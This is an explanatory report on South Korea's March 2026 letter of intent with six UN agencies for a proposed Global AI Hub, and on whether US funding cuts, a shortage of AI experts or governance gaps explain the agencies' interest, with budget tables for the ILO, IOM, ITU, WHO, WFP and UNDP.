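# Why UN agencies turned to South Korea for an AI hub in 2026

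## What did South Korea and six UN agencies agree in March 2026?

South Korea wants to host the Global AI Hub, a platform where international organisations would share artificial intelligence (AI) staff, computing power and projects. The Korean press also calls it the UN AI Hub. On 17 March 2026, in Geneva, the South Korean government and six UN agencies signed a letter of intent, a statement that they wish to cooperate. The agencies were the World Food Programme (WFP), the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the International Organization for Migration (IOM) and the International Labour Organization (ILO).

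The letter put six well-known organisations behind what had been a Korean proposal, though it did not create the hub. People began to ask what the agencies saw in the proposal. The answer has to explain both why they would want to share an AI hub at all and why they would agree to one in South Korea. These reasons can differ. An agency short of money or engineers has a reason to share a hub, but that reason applies equally to a hub in Geneva, where four of the six have their headquarters.

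### The six agencies and their money

UN agencies draw most of their income from two sources. Assessed contributions are the dues that a member state must pay. Voluntary contributions are money that a government or other donor gives by choice, often for a named purpose. The six signatories rely on them in very different proportions:

- The ILO brings governments, employers and trade unions together to set labour standards. Dues pay for its regular budget, and voluntary money pays for much of its project work in individual countries.
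- The IOM helps migrants and displaced people and advises governments on migration. Dues cover a small administrative budget. Nearly everything else is voluntary, and donors tie most of it to particular projects.
- The ITU coordinates the world's use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits and sets telecommunications standards. Each member state chooses its own level of contribution from a fixed scale and then owes that sum. Companies and universities that join pay fees as well.
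- The WHO coordinates international work on public health. It has both kinds of income, and voluntary contributions make up the larger part.
- The WFP delivers food aid and runs much of the transport behind other agencies' emergency work. It has no assessed dues and lives entirely on voluntary contributions.
- The UNDP helps poorer countries with economic development and public administration. Its funding is voluntary too.

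A government can end a voluntary contribution by not renewing it, but to stop paying dues it has to leave the organisation or fall into arrears. The WFP or the UNDP can therefore lose a large donor's money while that donor remains a UN member in good standing. Any Korean money for a hub would presumably be voluntary as well.

The six agencies also have little in common in their daily work. *South Korea's UN AI Push Enters a New Phase* (2026), an analysis from the local news site Breeze in Busan, uses these differences to suggest what the hub might do. It suggests that the ILO would bring questions about automation and retraining, the WHO the responsible use of AI in health systems, and the WFP logistics and delivery in the field. The UNDP would contribute its experience with public administration, the IOM its work on identity and cross-border data, and the ITU technical standards. This division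 of labour is plausible, but it is a journalist's inference from the agencies' mandates, not a list of tasks they accepted.

### From Seoul to Geneva and back

Kim Min-seok, South Korea's prime minister, convened the first meeting of a cross-government task force on Tuesday 10 March. According to his office's statement that day, summarised in MLex's *South Korea to initiate, host platform to coordinate AI issues* (2026), the task force would lead the creation of a new platform for coordinating AI matters across UN agencies and try to bring the platform's headquarters to Korea.

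News reports called this campaign a bid, which makes it sound as though the UN already had an institution on offer. The Indian news agency IANS, in *South Korea* (2026), described the hub instead as a new initiative that the Korean government had itself proposed. In March, then, Korea was asking the agencies to accept an idea as well as a location. (Korean politicians had been working on the idea for some time before that.)

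Kim was due to leave for the United States on Thursday 12 March, on a trip of about a week. IANS reported his plans that morning. In Washington, officials were trying to arrange a meeting with Vice President JD Vance, at which Kim could raise tariffs and a Korean bill supporting a promised $350 billion of investment in the United States. In New York, he planned to visit the UN, the children's agency UNICEF and the UNDP, and to discuss the hub with the heads of organisations there, including Secretary-General António Guterres. He would then go to Geneva for similar talks at the WHO, the ILO and the IOM.

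The itinerary included UNICEF, which did not sign in March, and left out the ITU and the WFP, which did. The list of partners may still have been changing a week before the ceremony, or Korean officials may have dealt with some agencies without the prime minister.

The fullest account of the signing is Diplomacy Beyond's *South Korea Signs Letter of Intent with Six UN Agencies* (2026). Before the ceremony, Kim met separately with three agency heads: Gilbert Houngbo of the ILO, Amy Pope of the IOM and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus of the WHO. Kim attended the signing, but Ryu Je-myung, the Second Vice Minister of Science and ICT (information and communications technology), signed for South Korea. Each agency sent a representative, but the article does not name them. Cha Ji-ho, a lawmaker from the governing Democratic Party, and Kim Woo-chang, the presidential secretary for AI policy, accompanied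 Kim.

The signing ceremony took place on Tuesday 17 March, Geneva time, which was then eight hours behind Seoul. Some reports are dated 18 March because the prime minister's office announced the signing that Wednesday, as Gokce (2026) reported for Turkey's Anadolu Agency in *South Korea signs letter of intent with 6 UN agencies*.

That Wednesday Kim also spoke by telephone for 20 minutes with Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president, who had requested the call. Kim asked Switzerland to take an interest in the hub, and Parmelin said he hoped to keep discussing it, according to *PM discusses AI hub cooperation with Swiss president* (2026), which the Lao news agency KPL took from South Korea's Yonhap. Switzerland had a stake because it hosts four of the six agencies. Parmelin's reported words show polite interest but fall well short of an endorsement.

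Back in Seoul, the government moved the project up to a national committee under the prime minister. Kim Woo-chang reported on progress and plans when the committee met on 24 March, according to a photograph caption in Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition for the AI Hub Amid Rival Bids* (2026). IANS had already called the prime minister head of a "bid committee" on 12 March, but this was most likely the task force under another name, since Diplomacy Beyond reports that Kim promised, around the time of the signing, to chair a new committee.

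### What the letter commits anyone to

There was probably one letter of intent with seven parties, rather than six separate letters. Diplomacy Beyond describes a single document, and both Gokce and KPL refer to "a letter of intent" with six agencies. Asia Business Daily, writing in May, refers to "letters of intent", and Digital Watch's *South Korea seeks support for global AI hub* mentions "agreements", but neither plural is strong evidence. The Asia Business Daily article is a machine-assisted translation from Korean, which doesn't usually distinguish singular from plural nouns, and the Digital Watch item is a short summary of other reporting. If there was one letter, all six agencies accepted the same wording, which had to be general enough to suit both a food-aid operation and a telecommunications standards body.

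Diplomacy Beyond also describes the six representatives as signing "on behalf of the UN", which is too broad. The six agencies signed, but the UN as a whole did not, and the Secretary-General does not appear among the parties.

Diplomacy Beyond reports that the letter is not binding and records each agency's willingness to engage further. An agency could therefore have withdrawn in April with only some embarrassment. Korea and the agencies left the hub's governance, structure and funding to later negotiation. None of the March reports gives a funding amount, staff size, city or opening date.

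A headquarters agreement would bind the parties. This is the treaty or contract by which a host country gives an international organisation legal status, immunities and working conditions. It settles whether the organisation can sign a lease, hire people and hold a bank account in its own name, whether local courts and police can reach its staff and files, who pays for the building, and how far the host government can interfere in what happens inside it. Breeze in Busan lists the matters that a letter of intent leaves unsettled, and they are roughly those that a headquarters agreement covers: legal status, privileges and immunities, staffing, financing, administrative autonomy and the host's share of the burden.

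South Korea already hosts the Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries and has its headquarters in Songdo, a district of Incheon. Breeze in Busan points out that the fund came there under a formal headquarters arrangement, which set out the fund's status, the treatment of its officials and Korea's obligations as host. The Korean state therefore knows how to negotiate such terms. By comparison, the AI hub was still at an early stage when Breeze in Busan published its analysis on 28 March. Nobody had announced a headquarters agreement, chosen a host city or published a roadmap.

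It was also uncertain whether the talks would produce a new organisation with its own headquarters. Breeze in Busan wrote that Korea might get something smaller, such as a training platform, a regional office to carry out projects, or a set of functions spread over several sites. Some of these would need far fewer legal arrangements than the Green Climate Fund did.

Still, once six agencies had signed the letter, Korean ministries had to start working out who would lead, which legal model would apply and how much the state would pay. Breeze in Busan gives this as the main reason to take the letter seriously. The committee of 24 March supports that account, but only by showing that meetings took place.

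### What the hub was supposed to do

Korean officials described the hub in several ways that month, and the descriptions are not of the same institution. In the 10 March statement, the hub would serve the UN's internal needs by letting agencies share AI infrastructure and run joint projects. Gokce and IANS relayed a government description in which UN bodies would also work with South Korea's public and private sectors on AI-based solutions to global problems. KPL reported that Kim described the hub to Parmelin as an international programme for advancing discussion of "technology, rules and education" in AI.

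An agency would judge shared computing as a service, by its price and reliability. A forum on rules is a diplomatic body, and governments would want a say in who runs it. Cooperation with Korean companies involves Korea's own commercial interest, which Kim acknowledged openly. Diplomacy Beyond quotes him calling the initiative part of a push to become a "global top 3 AI powerhouse". The vagueness about what the hub would be may have helped in March, since each agency could sign with a different hub in mind. It also makes the agencies' motives harder to determine, because they would have different reasons for wanting cheap computing than for wanting a new forum on rules.

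Breeze in Busan expected the hub to focus on practical work. Geneva already hosted the diplomatic work, including AI for Good, the ITU-led platform that links dozens of UN agencies and partner institutions. Training, demonstration projects and joint work between agencies had no established base, and Korea could more realistically offer to host those.

### How much the agencies confirmed

Almost all of the March record comes from the Korean side. Gokce attributes the news of the signing to the prime minister's office, MLex summarises a statement from that office, and KPL relies on the office for its account of the call with Parmelin. Diplomacy Beyond also relies on it for the report that the heads of the ILO, the IOM and the WHO expressed support and agreed to stay in close touch about the details. None of these four reports quotes anyone from the six agencies. The claim of support needs the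 most caution, since a government seeking partners will naturally describe a private meeting favourably.

The evidence for the signing itself is much stronger. Digital Today's *South Korea declares Global AI Hub vision with nine international organisations* reports that all six agencies took part in a declaration on the hub in Seoul in May, alongside three more UN bodies and five development banks. ITU's own *Launch of the Global AI Hub* (2026) confirms that its Secretary-General joined the event. So the agencies did mean to take part in something. Their reasons are much less clear from the March record, and commentators have offered three explanations: that American withdrawal from international bodies had left the agencies short of money, that they lacked people who know AI, and that rivalry between the United States and China had left a gap in AI governance that a hub might help fill.

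## How did commentators explain the agencies' interest?

Park Tae-woong, a Korean technology writer, gave an early explanation in March 2026 in the Kyunghyang Shinmun, a Seoul daily. He argued that the US withdrawal from 66 international bodies, which Washington announced in January, had caused a budget crisis, and that the agencies were short of AI expertise. He also argued that US-Chinese rivalry had left a gap in AI governance, meaning the rules, standards and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. In September 2025 Park had become head of the subcommittee on AI in the public sector at the National AI Strategy Committee, a presidential body, so his column is not an independent check on what officials said.

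### Money, experts and rivalry inside the UN

The people who ran the Korean bid gave a similar explanation two months later. In late May, Asia Business Daily reported that the UN had been unable to give AI proper attention, partly because the United States had suspended funding, and that the agencies could not draw up plans because they had no AI experts of their own. It attributed this account to the presidential office, the government and the ruling Democratic Party.

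Park and the officials therefore agree on two of his three claims. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Park advised the same government and may have heard the explanation from officials. They also differ on the money problem, which Park attributed to the American withdrawals and the officials to suspended funding. A suspension could hurt even an agency that was not among the 66 bodies.

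The officials also cited competition among UN organisations, which is not one of Park's three causes. Asia Business Daily does not explain what they were competing for. Rivalry could have mattered because an agency might prefer its own small AI programme to a joint one under another agency's control, and an offer from an outside government would get around that problem. But this explanation fits poorly with the claim that no agency had any AI experts, since agencies without AI work would have had little to defend. They could still have competed for donors' money or for the right to lead on AI.

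The Korean delegation proposed a two-stage plan. The UN would first build a joint AI platform, with specialist staff working in a single system, and each agency would then apply AI to its own projects. The officials credited this plan with much of their success. If they are right, saying the agencies "turned to" South Korea is slightly misleading, because the agencies were not looking for a host when the Koreans approached them.

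### How large was the governance gap?

Park's claim about governance has less support. Eleven days after the signing, Breeze in Busan described the map of international AI governance as "no longer blank". The UN General Assembly had already created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The outlet thought only the location of practical work, such as training, was still undecided. A shortage of places to run training courses is a much smaller problem than a lack of global rules, and it has little to do with rivalry between Washington and Beijing.

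Breeze in Busan wrote nothing about the American withdrawal, UN budgets or a shortage of AI staff, so its analysis neither supports nor contradicts Park's other two claims.

A view closer to Park's appears in ETNews' *[AI와 디지털전환] 유엔 글로벌 AI 허브, 대한민국이 설계하는 'AI 시대의 제네바'* (2026), a July column in a Korean technology newspaper. Its title describes the hub as a "Geneva of the AI age" designed by South Korea. The columnist, Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the Korean AI company 42Maru, wrote that the contest for dominance in AI had spread from technology to norms, data and talent. He wanted Korea to use the hub for international discussion of ethical principles, safety checks and the management of high-impact AI, so that the country would lead on norms instead of merely adopting technology.

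Kim, however, was writing about what Korea should do with the hub, and Korea's reasons for wanting it differ from the agencies'. Leading a discussion of AI norms would raise Korea's standing, but it is less clear how that would help the WFP, which delivers food. Kim expected people to judge the hub more by whether it solved real social problems, in areas such as health and disaster response, than by whether it owned high-performance models.

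### What the commentators stood to gain

The officials who spoke to Asia Business Daily were describing their own success, and their account makes the Korean plan look decisive by portraying the UN as lacking direction on AI until the Koreans became involved. They also had practical reasons to want favorable coverage in May, when the government was choosing a host city and discussing how much to put in the next year's budget for the hub. The newspaper also relays a senior UN official's praise for the speed of the agreement, but the official is unnamed and the remark came through the team of Cha Ji-ho, the lawmaker who had lobbied UN officials for the bid. The Korean officials' account could still be true, since they had sat in the meetings and were in a position to know what the agencies complained about.

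Kim Dong-hwan argued that the hub would probably end up as a diplomatic symbol unless Korean companies and research institutes could take part in its public projects, procurement, trials and research. He also asked for a separate route for Korean firms into international public markets. He has a commercial interest, because 42Maru could be one of those firms. Cha expressed a similar hope to Asia Business Daily, saying that designing global standards with UN agencies would create opportunities for Korean AI companies. Breeze in Busan, by contrast, argued that partner institutions would trust the hub only if it kept enough distance from the promotion of Korean industry.

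Korean cities also have a stake in the hub. In *'글로벌 AI 허브' 입지 선정 시동…전국 지자체 유치 경쟁 본격화*, the ETNews reporter Park Jong-jin (2026) wrote on 30 June that the government had obtained 500 million won for site selection from a supplementary budget that the National Assembly passed in April. He expected local governments across the country to compete. Asia Business Daily's *Gwangju Should Leap Forward as a Hub for International Cooperation* reports that the Gwangju Institute has already argued for its own city, citing Gwangju's public AI infrastructure and its association with democracy and human rights.

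Breeze in Busan is also a local outlet, and its analysis includes a case for Busan. It acknowledged that Songdo was the strongest general candidate but suggested that Busan could take work on ports, shipping and disaster response, which fits its view that Korea might spread the hub over several sites. But an outlet that wanted only to promote Busan would be unlikely to have stressed how little Korea had secured, so its doubts about the hub's progress deserve more weight than its ideas about how the hub might be divided.

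### Testing the reasons to want a hub

Most of these explanations would apply to a shared AI hub anywhere, so they first need to be tested as reasons for an agency to want a hub at all.

If a shortage of money was the main reason for the agencies' interest, those that lost the most American funding should have shown the most interest, and their interest should have grown after the cuts. The ITU is a useful comparison because it can also draw on fees from companies and universities. If it was as interested as the WFP, a shortage of money is a poor explanation for the interest of at least one of them.

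The hub would also have to save the agencies money or bring in more. A Korean promise to cover staff or computing costs that the agencies now pay themselves would be good evidence of this. Without such a promise, the budget crisis could make the agencies less interested in a hub, since an agency that is closing offices has a strong reason not to open another.

The officials' claim that the agencies had no AI experts would be false if any of the six had a working AI team before the Korean approach. A weaker claim, that they had too few, is harder to settle. It would be supported by posts that agencies could not fill, and by projects that stalled or went to contractors because no staff could do the work. Teams already building and running AI systems across an agency's main programmes would count against it.

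A shortage of specialists, even if real, would explain the agencies' interest only if the hub could relieve it. Asia Business Daily reported in May that the government was negotiating with the UN over how many staff would be sent and what share of them would be Korean. Moving specialists from Geneva or Rome to Korea might help the agencies share them, but only new hires, such as Korean engineers, would increase their number. The final staffing terms should therefore reveal much about which problem the hub is meant to solve.

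If rivalry between agencies was holding back their AI work, there should be signs of it from before the Korean offer, such as several agencies building nearly the same tool or a joint project collapsing because nobody could agree who would lead it. Joint AI projects that were already running well would count against this explanation.

The best evidence for the governance explanation is the work that the agencies assign to the hub. If that work includes negotiating standards or rules, it would support the explanation, unless existing UN bodies were already doing the same thing. A programme of training, shared computing and field projects would suggest a practical need instead. The six agencies may well differ on this, since the ITU and the ILO set standards and could use another forum for doing so, while the WFP and the IOM would have less need of one.

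A strategy paper or budget request from 2024 or 2025 for a shared AI platform would show that an agency wanted one before Korea proposed it. If no such document exists, the officials' story of a well-timed offer becomes more plausible.

The agencies may not have wanted the hub as badly as all of these explanations assume. The letter of intent was not binding, the request came from a prime minister, and refusing a willing donor has drawbacks. An agency could have signed out of politeness and a mild hope of Korean money. An agency that signed for these reasons would keep attending events and issuing friendly statements but commit none of its own staff or funds. A formal decision by an agency's governing body to join the hub would be strong evidence against this explanation.

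### Testing the reasons to choose Korea

The officials told Asia Business Daily that rival governments had offered far larger contributions. If so, a need for money could explain why the agencies wanted a host but not why they favoured Korea. The officials had an incentive to say that rivals offered more, since it lets them credit their own "competence and vision" for the result. The claim can only be checked against the actual offers, counting buildings, computing and staff as well as cash.

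An official from Cha's office gave Asia Business Daily several other reasons. Korea treated AI as a basic social good, which matched the UN's philosophy. (The government's phrase is an "AI basic society", in which everyone has access to the benefits of AI.) Korea also had a strong technology industry and the means to pay, and agencies could share data there without depending on the United States or China. Breeze in Busan was more cautious about Korea's independence, because the country is an American ally and cannot claim to be neutral. It put more weight on Korea's experience hosting the Green Climate Fund and on the AI Basic Act, a national law that took effect in January 2026.

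ETNews' *[ET시론] 아시아의 심장, 대한민국에 UN본부를* (2026), an opinion piece, makes a more general argument for a UN headquarters in South Korea: the UN has headquarters in New York, Geneva, Vienna and Nairobi but none in Asia, where nearly 60% of the world's people live. This argument applies equally to Japan, India and China, which the Korean officials named among the rival bidders.

| Reason to choose Korea | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
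|---|---|---|
| Korea had the best plan | Rivals offered money but no worked-out plan, and the agencies kept the two Korean stages | Rivals had similar plans, or the agencies redesigned the hub |
| Korea treats AI as a social good | Agencies gave this as a reason in their own documents | Only Korean officials mention it |
| Korea has the technology and can pay | Korea made firm offers of computing, engineers or funds that rivals did not match | Rivals offered more of the same things |
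| Data would not depend on the US or China | The hub runs on systems under Korean or UN control | The hub relies on American or Chinese cloud services or AI models |
| Korea has hosted a large fund and has an AI law | Agencies used the Green Climate Fund's terms as a model | The fund had serious trouble with its host, or agencies showed no interest in the law |
| The UN needs a larger presence in Asia | Agencies preferred Asian bidders in general | Agencies were equally willing to go to Switzerland |

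## Did American withdrawal and the UN's shortage of money push the agencies towards a host?

Park Tae-woong traced the agencies' interest to a memorandum that President Donald Trump signed on 7 January 2026, about ten weeks before the ceremony in Geneva. Trump ordered American departments to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them UN bodies, as soon as possible. The Federal Register published the full text as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026).

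*President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), a White House fact sheet, gives the official reasons for leaving. The White House argued that the bodies worked against American security, prosperity or sovereignty. It accused many of them of promoting "radical climate policies", global governance and ideological programmes, and others of handling important problems so badly that taxpayers' money would do more good elsewhere. Neither document mentions AI.

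Withdrawal means different things for different bodies. A government can leave the International Renewable Energy Agency, for example, because the agency has its own member states. But the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs is an office of the UN Secretariat, so a country cannot leave it without leaving the UN. For UN bodies, the memorandum therefore defines withdrawal as ending American participation or funding as far as the law allows.

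### None of the six is on the list

The list of 66 does not include the ILO, the IOM, the ITU, the WHO, the WFP or the UNDP, so the memorandum did not end American funding for any of them.

The withdrawal could still hurt some of the six agencies indirectly. The list includes the Peacebuilding Fund, which pays for projects that the UNDP, the IOM and other agencies carry out. It also includes the Chief Executives Board, where the heads of UN agencies coordinate their work, and the UN's staff college and training institute. If those shared bodies shrank, agencies might look for another place to pool their training. This argument is less direct than Park's, and it would need evidence that the six had relied on these bodies for AI work.

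American withdrawal may also have frightened the six agencies. Trump wrote in the memorandum that he was still reviewing other organisations, so the six had no guarantee that he would spare them.

The United States left the WHO through a separate, earlier decision. Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced the exit in *Termination of US Membership in the World Health Organization*, saying that all American funding and staffing for WHO work had ended. They also complained that the WHO had not approved the withdrawal and was claiming that the United States owed it compensation.

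Even Ban Ki-moon, the South Korean who led the UN from 2007 to 2016, has confused the two decisions. In June 2026 he told a forum on Jeju Island that he was angry about the US withdrawal from the 66 organizations, and he gave the WHO, UNESCO and the UN climate convention as examples (Lee, 2026, *Former UN chief slams US for leaving int'l organizations*). Of the three, only the climate convention is among the 66. The US decided to leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in July 2025.

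Most of the damage to these six agencies came from money that Washington had stopped sending in 2025, so Park named the wrong cause in their case. The Korean officials who spoke of suspended funding were closer to the facts.

### Unpaid dues and cancelled gifts

Since January 2025, the United States has paid only a small part of the dues it owes the UN, and it has ended most of its voluntary contributions to UN agencies and programmes, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026).

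When a member state doesn't pay its dues, the agency still has an approved budget and a legal claim to the money, which may arrive a year or two late. Managers therefore tend to freeze hiring, draw on reserves and wait. But if a donor cancels a gift, the agency has no claim to the money and usually has to close the project it paid for.

Congress contributed to both the American withdrawal and the UN's shortage of money. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2025), a briefing for American lawmakers, reports that a law of July 2025 cancelled $201.8 million that Congress had already approved for dues to international organisations. The law also cancelled all $436.9 million in the account that had traditionally funded voluntary core contributions to UN funds and programmes. Accounts for refugees and disaster relief had also provided voluntary funding to the UN, and the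 administration decided how to allocate that money.

The White House wanted to go further, and asked Congress for $263.8 million for dues in the 2026 financial year, 83% less than Congress had originally approved for 2025. It said the money was for organisations that make America safer, and the ITU was one of the few it named. The ITU therefore had the least to fear from Washington of the six agencies that signed the Korean letter.

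### What each agency lost

The agencies budget in different currencies and over different periods, so their losses are only roughly comparable. The ITU figures below come from its report on its 2025 savings, *Affectation des économies réalisées dans le cadre de l'exécution du budget* (2026), and the WFP figures come from a presentation that WFP (2026) gave to its executive board in September. The others come from press reports, some of which draw on internal documents: BusinessWorld's *ILO could face job losses if US does not pay dues* (2025), Farge (2025) on the IOM for Reuters, and GDN Online on the WHO.

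| Agency | US position in 2026 | American money before the cuts | Losses in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | Member, behind on its dues | 22% of dues, plus voluntary projects | About 225 jobs in 2025; up to 295 more posts at risk in 2026–27 |
| IOM | Member | Largest donor | Budget down from $4 billion to a projected $2.89 billion in 2025 |
| ITU | Member | Among the largest payers of dues | None in 2025, when it saved 11.44 million Swiss francs |
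| WHO | Left on 22 January 2026 | About 18% of all funding | 2,371 fewer posts by June 2026; a $1.06 billion funding gap |
| WFP | Donor | 45% of contributions in 2024 | Contributions down from $9.8 billion in 2024 to $6.5 billion in 2025 |
| UNDP | Donor | Gifts, with no dues | Core American gifts at risk; amount unclear |

The WFP and the UNDP have no separate membership that a country could leave, so the table lists the United States as a donor to both.

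The ILO lost both voluntary contributions and dues from the United States. It cut 225 jobs after Washington reduced its voluntary contributions, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters in May 2025. That August the administration moved to cancel another $107 million for the ILO, according to a Reuters story in GDN Online. The United States also stopped paying its dues. By 24 April 2026 it owed more than 173 million Swiss francs (about $220 million) for the previous two years, and its 2026 contribution would add another 84 million francs, AFP reported in Columbia Gorge News (2026). Gilbert Houngbo, the ILO's director-general, had expected both losses. He said "our challenge is double" because the United States was the largest source of both dues and voluntary contributions, according to Arise News' *ILO slashes 225 jobs following US funding cuts*.

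But other members owed the ILO money too. In late 2025 Houngbo put the total shortfall from late-paying members at around 250 million francs, almost a third of the budget, according to Ratopati's *UN labour agency approves reforms following aid cuts*. He expected to cut the 2026–27 budget by 15 to 20% if the money did not come. Swissinfo reported that he had also said American decisions hurt the ILO less than they hurt humanitarian agencies.

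The IOM is one of those humanitarian agencies. In March 2025, IOM director-general Amy Pope told member states to expect even bigger programme cuts in 2026. UN Geneva's *UN migration agency forced restructure amid significant budget cuts* (2025) reports that the agency had already begun moving posts to cheaper regional offices and country missions. The WHO had halved its management team by late 2025. Trump had frozen its American funding on the day he ordered the withdrawal, so the WHO had already begun to absorb the loss when the formal exit came a year later.

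The ITU made savings in 2025, which its Secretary-General attributed to higher income than expected and strict control of spending. She proposed putting 1.2 million francs of the money into a programme for young professionals. One surplus does not mean the ITU was rich, and it may have been saving in case American dues stopped later. But it signed the same letter as the WFP and the WHO without suffering losses anything like theirs, so a budget crisis is a poor explanation for its signature.

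### The WFP's budget from 2024 to 2026

The harm from American decisions is clearest at the WFP, because it publishes its income by donor. The figures are in billions of dollars, and those for 2026 are a forecast.

| Source | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.44 | 2.07 | 1.97 |
| Other donor governments in the OECD's aid committee | 3.84 | 3.14 | 2.60 |
| Everyone else | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.82 |
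| Total | 9.8 | 6.5 | 6.4 |

(The OECD is a club of mostly rich countries. "Everyone else" covers other governments, the countries where the WFP works, development banks, UN funds and private donors. The 2024 figures add up to slightly less than the WFP's stated total.)

The WFP's funding fell by $3.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. A little over 70% of the drop came from the United States, whose contributions fell by $2.37 billion, or 53%. The other OECD donors gave $700 million less.

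In 2026, the year of the Korean letter, the WFP expected American contributions to fall by only another $100 million, while other OECD governments cut theirs by $540 million. Increases from other donors nearly covered both losses. By the time the WFP signed, its American funding had more or less stopped falling, though at less than half its earlier level, and its wealthy European and Asian donors had become the larger new concern.

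The WFP's funding in 2025 also looks less extreme against the longer record. The agency raised $6.1 billion in 2017, less than in 2025 before adjusting for inflation. But it had since grown to handle far larger sums, which peaked at $14.2 billion in 2022, and it could no longer pay for all its staff and offices. In spring 2025 its managers told staff that they would cut the workforce by 25 to 30%, which could affect up to 6,000 roles, according to Devex's *WFP to cut up to 30% of staff amid aid shortfall* (2025).

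Headquarters budgets shrank too. The WFP pays for its central staff and systems largely through a charge, normally 6.5%, on the contributions it receives, so its central budget falls when donors give less. For 2026 its managers proposed a support budget of $380 million, 21% below the approved figure for 2025, according to WFP's *Management Plan for 2026-2028 at a Glance*. They proposed $366.4 million for 2027. An agency would normally pay for a central AI team out of a budget like this, so the cuts give some support to the idea that a shortage of money pushed the agencies towards a host.

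### The UN's own cash crisis and UN80

Much of the news about a UN budget crisis in 2026 concerned the UN's regular budget, which pays for the Secretariat, the General Assembly and the Security Council. The six agencies have their own budgets, so the Secretariat running out of money does not stop the WHO or the WFP from paying salaries.

The UN's cash crisis was nonetheless real. In late January, Secretary-General António Guterres wrote to every member state to warn of "imminent financial collapse". He said cash for the regular budget could run out by July, the Associated Press reported in Newsday. The United States paid about $160 million in February. On 1 July, the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the regular budget had no cash beyond August, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026).

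An old accounting rule had made the shortage worse. At the end of each budget period, the UN had to credit unspent funds to its members, including those that had not paid. If the United States paid late, the UN spent less than planned and then had to credit members for the unspent amount, even though it had never received some of that money. On 30 June the General Assembly suspended the rule for a four-year trial, so that the UN would return only money it had. Ramanathan said that the regular budget would otherwise have lost $420 million in January 2027.

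The United States eased the UN's shortage of money somewhat in September by paying $725 million towards the regular budget and $102 million towards peacekeeping. It still owed roughly $4.2 billion, as the financial controller Jose Navarro noted in *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus. The US government disputes the size of the debt, according to *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

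Guterres had meanwhile been cutting costs through UN80, a reform he launched in March 2025. The United Nations' *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) sets out its three parts: more efficient operations, a review of the tasks that member states have given the UN, and changes to its structure. For 2026 he proposed cutting the budget by 15% and posts by almost 19%. IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* reports that the General Assembly approved $3.45 billion, about 7% less than in 2025. By October 2026 the Secretariat had given up 3,116 regular-budget posts. Guterres then asked for a further 1.2% cut for 2027, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026).

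UN80 is probably more directly connected to the hub than the Secretariat's cash shortage is, because it made sharing services an official aim. The Secretariat merged its payroll operations and opened common administrative platforms in New York and Bangkok. The WFP took a leading part and asked its board for $7.2 million in 2027 for shared supply chains, identity checks and back-office work across the UN. Agencies that were already discussing joint payrolls and warehouses would have found a shared AI platform easy to understand. Their leaders could also cite the proposal when member states asked about duplication.

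But the same reform works against a Korean location because it moves staff to cheaper cities. The largest group in the 2027 proposal would go to Nairobi. South Korea could compete with Nairobi on cost only by paying much of the bill itself, and nobody had announced such terms when the agencies signed.

### Would an agency short of money want a hub?

The best argument that the shortage of money pushed agencies towards a host is that they had little they could spend as they chose. In 2025 only $850 million of the WFP's contributions, or 13%, came with few or no conditions, down from $1.1 billion the year before, according to its draft management plan for 2027–2029 (WFP, 2026). A manager can't use money that a government gave for food in Sudan to hire a machine-learning engineer in Rome. At the ILO, Houngbo had stopped recruiting from outside the organisation, so even a department with a good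 case for an AI specialist might not have been able to hire one. A host government that paid for engineers and computing would supply what agencies can rarely buy with project money.

The sums that a host could save the agencies look small next to the funding they have lost. The WFP set aside $60 million for a digital plan in 2026 and asked for another $10 million to extend it with AI in 2027. If South Korea paid for all of it, the saving would equal about 2% of what the WFP lost between 2024 and 2025. South Korea's dues to the UN regular budget are also small compared with the 22% that the United States is supposed to pay. Its share is 2.349%, the ninth largest, as the former ITU official Kim Eun-ju (2026) notes in *이제 한국이 신뢰 회복을 이끌 때다*, an article urging South Korea to lead in restoring trust in the UN. That comes to roughly $81 million for 2026. A hub of any plausible size might ease the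 pressure on a technology department's budget, but it could not replace American funding.

It is also unclear whether the WFP needed the help. Its managers planned to take the $10 million for AI from a reserve that would still hold $245.8 million at the end of 2027, well above the target of $152.7 million. Although they were cutting staff and closing country offices in Tunisia, North Korea and Moldova, they funded AI because they expected it to pay for itself. The WFP credits its supply-chain planning tools with $11.8 million in efficiency gains in 2025, and it expects to double that by using them worldwide. A shortage of money can therefore make AI more attractive to an agency without making the agency want a new institution in another country.

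Other agencies had less room in their budgets. The ILO's governing body met on 23 March 2026, six days after the signing in Geneva, to consider a reform plan and emergency measures in case members failed to pay. According to Co-op News' *ILO restructure puts pressure on co-ops and social economy unit* (2026), the plan left the future of the ILO's work on co-operatives uncertain, although that work goes back more than a century. Officials defending an old programme at such a meeting would have had good reason to object if the ILO put its own money into a Korean AI hub, but much less reason to object to a letter that committed it to nothing.

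The ILO was also trying to spend less in Geneva. Houngbo had raised the possibility of moving some operations out of the city and said the ILO could rent out two or three floors of its headquarters. A free office abroad might have appealed to him, but his plans were to move existing work somewhere cheaper, and the Korean hub would have been an extra site.

### Who signed, and when

The list of agencies that signed does not closely match the list of those that lost money. The UN Population Fund was on Trump's list but did not sign. The United States had also cancelled grants to it worth about $380 million in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?*. The UN refugee agency, one of the three largest recipients of American money in 2024, did not sign either. The ITU signed even though it had money left over.

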